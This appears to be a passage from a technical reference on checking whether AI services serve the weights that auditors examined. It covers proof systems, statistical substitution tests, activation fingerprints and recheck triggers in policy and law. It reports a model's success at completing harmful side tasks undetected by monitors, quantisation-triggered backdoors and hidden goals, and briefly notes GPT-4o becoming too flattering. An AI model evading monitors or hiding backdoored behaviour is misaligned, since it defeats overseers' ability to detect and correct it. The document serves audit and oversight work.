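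| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 58.8 s for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | by default, one most-likely next token; hides the weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | the whole answer, including random choices and where it stops; does not hide the weights |

The 58.8 seconds come from *Maverick* (2026), which also reports that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. FlashProve needs about 9 seconds per prompt of that length when prompts are in batches of 24. The older proof system could add 15 minutes per token for a model with only 13 billion weights.

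Other systems make trade-offs to handle larger models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights by proving only a sample of its layers, in a single run. *Maverick*, a separate system from the Llama model of the same name, requires no work from the server beyond the inference itself. The customer's computer does the checking, using 3.3 gigabytes of stored data instead of the model's 400.

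Neither FlashProve nor Sable is ready to prove every answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A company could record all its answers and prove a random 1% of them afterwards, which would add roughly 40% to 95% to its computing. If it had used a different model for 5% of answers, 100 such proofs would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of detecting this. They would probably miss a swap that affected only a few targeted users.

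Closed models need a proof system that hides the weights. Each Sable proof reveals a little about them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the model. FlashProve avoids this leak, but one commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. Both systems rely on hash functions rather than public-key signatures, so a weakness in those signatures would not let anyone forge their proofs.

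The most important limit for findings about internals is that both systems produce proofs for an integer version of the model, because a proof needs a computation with one exact result and ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The integer version is in effect another quantised copy with its own activations, so a probe threshold set on the 16-bit model may not suit it. The auditor should therefore examine the integer version, and the company should serve that same version.

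In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to remove this limit by proving answers from ordinary serving software. So far the system has produced a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, which took 450 seconds, and for parts of larger models. Song has not yet shown that the version used for the 450-second proof keeps the weights secret.

A company could eventually prove a probe's score on a customer's prompt without revealing the activations or the weights. Sable already commits to every activation the model computes, and a linear probe adds only one weighted sum for each token it reads. None of these systems includes a probe yet.

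## Testing a served model from outside

Attestation reports and zero-knowledge proofs both need the company's help, and most services offer neither. Users of these services only send and receive text, so any evidence about which weights produced an answer has to come from the answers themselves. A tester also needs reference answers to compare them with. Anyone with enough hardware can generate these for an open model by running the published weights, but only the developer can do so for a closed model.

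### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same weights can give many different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore collects many answers from both the service and the reference weights, using the same prompts and settings. The tester then uses a two-sample test to check whether the two sets differ more than two sets from a single model would.

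Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are the reference weights' answers to a prompt, q and q′ are the service's answers to the same prompt, and E is the average. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

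Suppose the reference weights continue a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the service gives "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers agree at two positions, and so do the two service answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one service answer agree at 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

To check whether chance could explain this score, the tester shuffles the four answers into two new groups and recomputes the statistic. The other two possible splits give 0 and −3. The real split has the highest score, but with only three splits, that would happen by chance one time in three. With ten answers from each source, there are 92,378 splits, so the tester can distinguish a real difference from chance.

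### The 2024 audit of Llama services

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. For each of 25 prompts from Wikipedia, they collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens from each model, and they accepted a 5% false alarm rate. The median detection rate was 77.4% across quantised copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden bias in word choice that identifies the text later). The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected a full fine-tune of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data were code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text.

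In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine companies. An endpoint passed if its outputs matched those of Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints matched neither. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia prompts, the outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

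This doesn't prove that 11 endpoints ran different weights. A provider also changes the distribution of answers if it adds a system prompt or uses a different temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Perplexity's answers looked less varied than the reference answers, and either its settings or its weights could be the cause.

### Mixed traffic and close relatives

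Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got worse results with the same test in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. It did better on Llama models with 70 billion weights, but only when the 8-bit copy answered most requests. When the copy answered 20% of them, the test did no better than chance.

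Other text-only checks did no better. Classifiers trained to tell quantised copies from the originals were right about half the time. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and a system prompt can supply a false name. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

Partial failures also happen by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

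Scoring each answer separately makes a partial swap easier to find. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run every returned answer through the weights of the advertised model and compute

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

The surprisal s_t of the token at position t is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprisal of tokens sampled from the model at that position. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Its own answers contain three of the unlikely tokens on average, and an answer with nine of them scores 3.65.

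The tester first finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, which corrects for many differences in the provider's settings. They then count the answers that score above 3 and compare the count with those from a range of legitimate configurations. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The table shows how often the test detected a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model.

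| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 89% | 100% |

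The previous release is the hardest substitute to detect and, if a service is slow to update, the most likely one. Both hosts served the same release, so the gap between 69% and 0% presumably comes from their default settings. With longer answers from the developer's platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests.

Mei and colleagues treat 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations, so their test is largely insensitive to quantisation by design. That suits a customer who wants to know whether a cheaper model is answering, but it works poorly for someone relying on a safety finding, because the attacks in *ReQOR* produce models that misbehave only after quantisation.

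Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, need no weights at all. They ask for random digits or strings, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. The tester learns how often answers from a trusted endpoint look unusual (α) and how often a substitute's do (q). If a share f of the suspect service's answers look unusual, the estimated share of substituted requests is

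ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

With α at 2%, q at 42% and f at 10%, the estimate is 20%. On pairs of models that the method could separate well, it detected substitution in an average of 85% of tests when 30% of requests were sent to a substitute model, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

This method can check resellers of a closed model against the developer's own service. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed a fingerprint check, including one sold as GPT-5 that resembled the small model GLM-4-9B. But the method can't reveal whether the developer itself serves different weights from those its researchers examined.

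### Watching a service for changes

A tester without the weights can record how a service behaves on one date and check for changes later. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and average the returned log probabilities over repeated requests.

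In tests on 290 altered copies of five models with up to 8 billion weights, the method separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. It could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. LoRA adapters were hard to detect with every method because they change the weights very little. After 256 training steps, an adapter had changed a small Qwen model's weights about 250 times less than full fine-tuning had.

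The team then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Nobody therefore knows how many of the 37 were real, or whether the weights or only the serving software changed.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the others, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, and send those prompts at the lowest temperature available. At a temperature of 0.01, raising one of two tied logits by 0.02 changes the split between the tokens from 50:50 to 88:12. At a temperature of 1, the same change would give 50.5:49.5. To find these prompts, they send random inputs three times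 each and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tried.

Both methods compare a service with its own past. If it was already running other weights when the monitoring began, neither would reveal this.

### Why the same weights give different answers

A more direct check would be to request the most likely token at every step, which should remove all randomness, and compare the text with a local copy's output. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts on two open models, and no answer from the services exactly matched the local one.

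The cause is again rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change that order, so a user's result depends slightly on how busy the server is. The order also differs between GPUs and between programs. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, other users' tokens can also affect which sub-networks have room for a given token. These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different answers in 1,000 such runs of one prompt.

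Special GPU code can make runs identical on fixed hardware, but a tester rarely has the same hardware and software as the service. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the two computations are. The service and the verifier use the same random seed. The verifier runs the finished answer through the reference weights and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. If its choice is v and the service's is c, the score is

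δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

where ℓ is a token's logit, T is the temperature and g is the random number that the seed assigns to that token. The verifier picks the token with the highest total. If the totals are 14.31 for "cat" and 14.30 for "dog", and the service chose "dog", the gap of 0.01 could easily be rounding. A gap of 2 probably isn't.

To set a tolerance, the team ran the reference weights on two kinds of GPU, with the model on one chip or split across four, and recorded the differences. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits, took thousands of tokens to detect.

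For one Qwen model, however, switching to a different serving program produced gaps about as large as this 8-bit storage did, even with the correct weights and settings. The team excluded that program from the honest set, so the tolerance is partly a decision about which differences matter. For a finding about a probe, the natural tolerance is the largest change in the probe's score that would leave the finding valid, and gaps between tokens don't measure that.

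### Fingerprints of activations

Slightly different models usually choose the same token, so most of the differences between them don't appear in the text, and comparing activations reveals more. In a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the service multiplies an activation a by a random matrix P, which the service and the verifier both generate from a shared seed, and sends the short result f = Pa. The verifier computes the same product from the reference weights and measures the distance between the two results. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so eight or 32 numbers can replace thousands. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly.

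An older method, TOPLOC, sends the largest values of the final activation instead and needs more data for the same accuracy. SVIP requires more help from the provider, which must return the model's hidden states (its activations). According to Jin and colleagues, SVIP uses specially designed tasks to verify the model's identity, but covers only cases where the provider answers with a cheaper model.

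A matching fingerprint shows that the reference weights processed the text, but another model could have written it. This substitution wouldn't save a provider money, because it would still have to run the reference model. Someone hiding a harmful model might accept the expense. Also checking the tokens against a shared seed would make the substitution much harder.

Fingerprints give an auditor more information than the other methods in this section about whether a finding on internals applies to the served model. A fingerprint made from a few random projections could still miss a small shift along a probe's direction. The service could also include the probe's score in the fingerprint, although Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

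### What a result means for a finding about internals

A service that passes a well-designed test is unlikely to be running an unrelated model, or a heavily quantised version of the right one if the test is sensitive to quantisation. But its weights may still differ enough from those examined to make a probe less reliable. The MMD test distinguished the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time, and Shire and Kim found that moving between the base versions of the same two models tripled a frozen probe's false-positive rate.

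More samples don't help if none of them exposes the change, for example because no prompt contains a backdoor's trigger. If a service sends one account in 10,000 to different weights, a tester with 20 accounts has a 0.2% chance of having an affected account. Ordinary test prompts also never reach a fallback model that answers only questions about cybersecurity or biology.

A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't refute the finding. Mei and colleagues flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. That endpoint's provider openly adds a system prompt. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public Llama services, two of the three that diverged most were using an older chat template. In such cases the weights may be correct, but an auditor who recorded a different prompt or template would still have to measure the probe again.

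### What a closed lab would have to provide

To test a closed model, an auditor needs at least a set of reference answers from the examined weights. The auditor would choose the prompts and keep them secret until the session. The company would load the weight files while the auditor confirms their digest, then generate answers with the system prompt, template and temperature that the service uses. Without that supervision, the company could produce the reference answers with the served model, and the service would pass the test whatever model it was running. The auditor would then send the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts, so that the company could not single them out.

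Log probabilities from both sides would make this comparison more sensitive. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned them for up to 20 tokens and Anthropic's returned none.

Replaying real traffic would provide stronger evidence. The company would record its answers with the seeds and activation fingerprints, and the auditor would later recompute a random selection of them with the examined weights. The company could not prepare for the test because it would not know in advance which answers the auditor would pick. The auditor would also need the sampling code, the number format and any adapters. The recomputation can run on the company's machines, so the weights need not leave them. AFTUNE's spot checks, which Jin and colleagues designed for both inference and fine-tuning, work similarly.

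Random selection still tends to miss rare routes. If different weights answer one request in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 9.5% chance of including any from those weights. So the company would also have to disclose its routing rules and let the auditor draw samples from each route.

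## Deciding when a finding must be checked again

An auditor who discovers that a served model has changed still has to decide whether to examine it again. Most company and government rules on this call for a new review when a model becomes more capable or its training compute passes a set amount. Those are poor signals of whether findings about internals still hold, because a short fine-tune can make a probe's threshold inaccurate or add a backdoor without making the model more capable.

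### Triggers in company policies

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to producing a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must analyse any newly released model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For models that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to do this analysis after determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

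"Significantly" has no numerical definition, though version 2 of the policy set thresholds of a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0, dated to 22 September 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, instead requires a further assessment when a model gains meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Outsiders could have checked the old thresholds more easily, but a week of fine-tuning would not have reached them either.

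Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies make little use of model internals. Anthropic plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" for models that could automate AI research, but sets no rule for repeating the interpretability work on a later checkpoint. Google DeepMind's framework relies on monitoring the written reasoning of models that might deceive their developers.

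Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. It sorts capabilities into tiers and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach higher tiers. Anthropic's published summary of the framework also covers weight protection and incident response, but not model internals. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. That makes sense for capabilities, which usually grow gradually, but a backdoor introduced in the last week of training would not show up as a trend across earlier snapshots.

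OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the next level, "Critical", for cybersecurity. The capability trigger therefore works for its intended purpose.

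OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) contains a more useful idea for findings about internals. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable "conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The recheck conditions in the auditor's signed finding serve the same purpose. But the framework's risk assessment sections rely on capability tests, red-teaming and monitoring after release, and do not mention internals.

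OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would trigger checks during training and catch some problems earlier, but it would also produce more evidence about checkpoints that nobody outside the company will ever use.

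### Triggers in law

Ansari points out that current laws on advanced AI impose duties based on training compute and apply them to the trained model. Under EU law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance, although doing so is not conclusive evidence of it.

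Under the Code, developers should assess risks continuously over a model's life. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think something has "materially undermined" their justification for accepting the risks. One example is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. A tendency to deceive is a propensity, so evidence of a new hidden goal would seem to qualify. This makes the Code's trigger the most suitable of those discussed here for findings about internals. However, its examples do not include a change in internals without a known change in behaviour.

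The Code also lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example policy for an imaginary developer that follows the Code, requires such a model to score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and to have no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. A fine-tune with a secret backdoor could meet both conditions, because its benchmark scores would stay the same and nobody would know about the difference.

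Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a customer would have to fine-tune all its weights on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation examples, even at 10,000 tokens each, would total 8 billion tokens, or 0.16% of those 5 trillion. The guidelines are meant to decide who has legal duties, and a high threshold protects small companies there, but it is far too high for deciding whether safety findings still apply.

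California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). They must publish a new transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves each developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. It sets no requirements for findings about a model's internals.

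The state doesn't routinely check those decisions either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also notes that the law's compute threshold missed DeepSeek's models, which US government tests had found much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. From 2027, a state department must report every year on whether the thresholds need to change.

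### Updating a risk report by its changes

Anthropic does not write a new risk argument for every model. Its August 2026 risk report covers its models as of 15 July and argues through numbered claims that the risk from misalignment is low. The Mythos 5.1 card states that the core of this argument largely still applies and describes only the claims that the new model affects.

Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mythos 5.1 weakened the evidence for it by scoring 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. But Anthropic had also replaced the monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time against the old monitor, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded against the new one 22% of the time without written reasoning and 13.9%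 with it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at evading current oversight than Mythos Preview was at evading the oversight in place when it was released.

That conclusion is about a model and a monitor together, so it could become false if Anthropic went back to a weaker monitor to save money, even if the weights stayed the same.

Anthropic kept the same strength for Claim 2, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, because it had seen nothing worse in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5. It rated the evidence from its alignment assessment as somewhat weaker because staff had used the new model for less time. That assessment includes activation readings from an early snapshot, but Anthropic did not cite the difference between snapshots as another reason for caution.

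Reporting only the changes saves work and shows readers what Anthropic reconsidered. The method assumes that the August argument was sound, that Anthropic recognised every claim the new model affects, and that small changes have not accumulated into a large one over successive updates, as they can. The last assumption is safer for Claim 1, where the comparison is with a model from April, than for Claim 2, where it is only with the previous Mythos model.

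Anthropic used the method again for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low. Each model also scores slightly higher than the last on tests for biological risks. Mowshowitz wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The full risk report every three to six months limits this problem if Anthropic re-examines the old claims each time instead of copying them.

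Anthropic applies conclusions about stronger models to weaker ones. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) concludes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds for weapons and automated research, because Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach them and Sonnet 5.5 is no more capable overall. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, only automated tests for biological and chemical weapons, without the usual trials with human experts.

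Applying a more capable model's results to a less capable one is reasonable for capabilities, although the less capable model can still score higher on some tests. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test about RNA sequences. The approach does not work for alignment, and Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's alignment separately because "a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk". Findings about internals are even harder to transfer, since using a probe or feature from Opus 5.5 on Haiku 5.5 would first require a fitted map between the two models and a new test.

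### Auditors inside the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reproduces in the card, shows how limited outside access was at the time. METR had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold, and it could not have confirmed which weights produced the responses to its prompts.

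Auditors gained much more access that autumn. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto the reports themselves.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They are to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, partly in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so the programme could produce outside findings about internals.

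The White House has also set a deadline for other companies. On 29 September, several developers signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

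Whether any of these auditors can confirm which weights a company released depends on the details of their access. METR's staff at Anthropic can probably look up which checkpoint went into service. That would be good evidence against an honest mix-up, but it depends on the company's own records. To confirm this independently, they would need to hash the files on the production servers with their own program, and keep doing so after the release. An assessor who examines a model in OpenAI's secure environment would still have to establish that customers get the same files. An agreed scope that covers alignment and monitoring might not include the production servers.

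The accord's auditors may have an advantage here, because auditors routinely check internal controls. A control could require the company to record the root hash of every model it serves and explain each change. If the January standards include this requirement, auditors could test compliance by sampling servers, much as financial auditors count a sample of the stock in a warehouse.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

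Medical regulators already have a way to deal with products that change often. Since 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" for approval along with the device. In guidance on AI products finalised in December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

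For example, the maker of software that finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would name the test set and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If the retrained version fell below that rate, the maker could not release it under the plan.

An AI developer and an auditor could agree on a similar plan for a probe. Standard 8-bit quantisation might need no new review as long as the probe flags between 0.5% and 2% of stored benign prompts and at least 50% of stored harmful ones. They would set these limits before seeing the results, so the developer could not decide afterwards that a bad result was good enough.

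The comparison with medicine has limits. The maker of the stroke software can count missed strokes after every change, but nobody can measure the absence of a hidden goal in a comparable way. A plan could specify how to repeat the search for one, but could not guarantee that finding nothing means there is none. The agency also approves the device's plan before the first sale, while a developer of language models would have to find an auditor willing to do this. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after sale, but it applies to uses such as hiring, not to general-purpose models themselves.

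### The least recheck for each change

The table is original to this reference. It combines the measured effects of updates with the four kinds of finding, and gives the smallest recheck that seems defensible in each case.

| Change | Probe at a set threshold | Feature or direction is present | Part of the model causes a behaviour | No hidden goal or backdoor found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name only | Confirm digests and settings | Confirm digests and settings | Confirm digests and settings | Confirm digests and settings |
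| New system prompt, chat template or serving software | Re-score stored harmful and benign prompts | Check a few examples | Repeat the intervention on a few prompts | Repeat part of the search under the new conditions |
| Standard quantisation | Re-score stored prompts; reset the threshold if needed | Check a few examples | Repeat the intervention on a small sample | Rebuild the file exactly, then repeat part of the search on the compressed copy |
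| Adapter or short fine-tune | Re-score labelled prompts; retrain if the ranking is worse | Reread the texts that activate it most | Repeat the whole intervention test | Inspect the training data, compare the versions and repeat the search |
| New post-training on the same base | Retrain and test as a new probe | Measure misses and false alarms on labelled examples | Locate the mechanism again | Search again with tools refitted to the new version |
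| New base model | Build a new probe, or carry one over and test it as new | Find it again | Locate the mechanism again | Start a new search |

The first column has the best evidence, from tests by Duan and by Shire and Kim. The second and third columns are based on fewer studies, and they require more checking after post-training, mainly because of feature drift and changes in refusal directions.

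The entries in the last column come from reasoning alone, because no study has measured how often an ordinary update introduces a hidden goal. After quantisation, the exact rebuild guards against tampering during the conversion, and the repeated search guards against attacks like those in *ReQOR*.

If a developer adds a fallback model to a service, that model needs evidence of its own.

### The case against frequent rechecks

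Between 1 September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, most of them for general use. If each had needed a two-week outside assessment like METR's, which barely touched internals, one team would have been busy for all ten weeks. Safety work also competes for computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Rerunning old tests also leaves researchers less time to find new problems.

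Delaying an update for checks can make users less safe if the update fixes a dangerous fault. The developer can sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint instead, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering, and a matching digest is enough to show that the old findings apply again. But if no earlier version is good enough, a strict rule would keep the faulty model in service while examiners studied its replacement.

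Checklists also go out of date. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It plans to drop a test in which models design DNA that evades screening, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work. A regulation that named those tests would have kept companies running them. Stored prompts for a probe also go out of date as users and attackers change what they write.

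When a trigger requires costly action, companies also have a reason to avoid setting it off. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as one justification for replacing the company's earlier policy. Under that policy, reaching a higher threshold could have forced costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A developer that decides for itself whether a modification is "substantial" has the same incentive to decide that it is not.

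These objections are strong against repeating a full examination after every update, but much weaker against the lighter checks in the table, because re-scoring a few thousand stored prompts takes little computing and no new labels. A sensible rule would require those checks whenever a digest or a recorded setting changes, a trigger the developer doesn't have to interpret, and a full examination when a result falls outside limits agreed in advance.

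Quick checks would not reveal a new hidden goal, so searches for one need a separate schedule. A developer could repeat the search after any new post-training, and otherwise at fixed intervals, such as the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports. Some updates between searches would go unsearched, so a company that relies on an older search should publish which checkpoint it covered.
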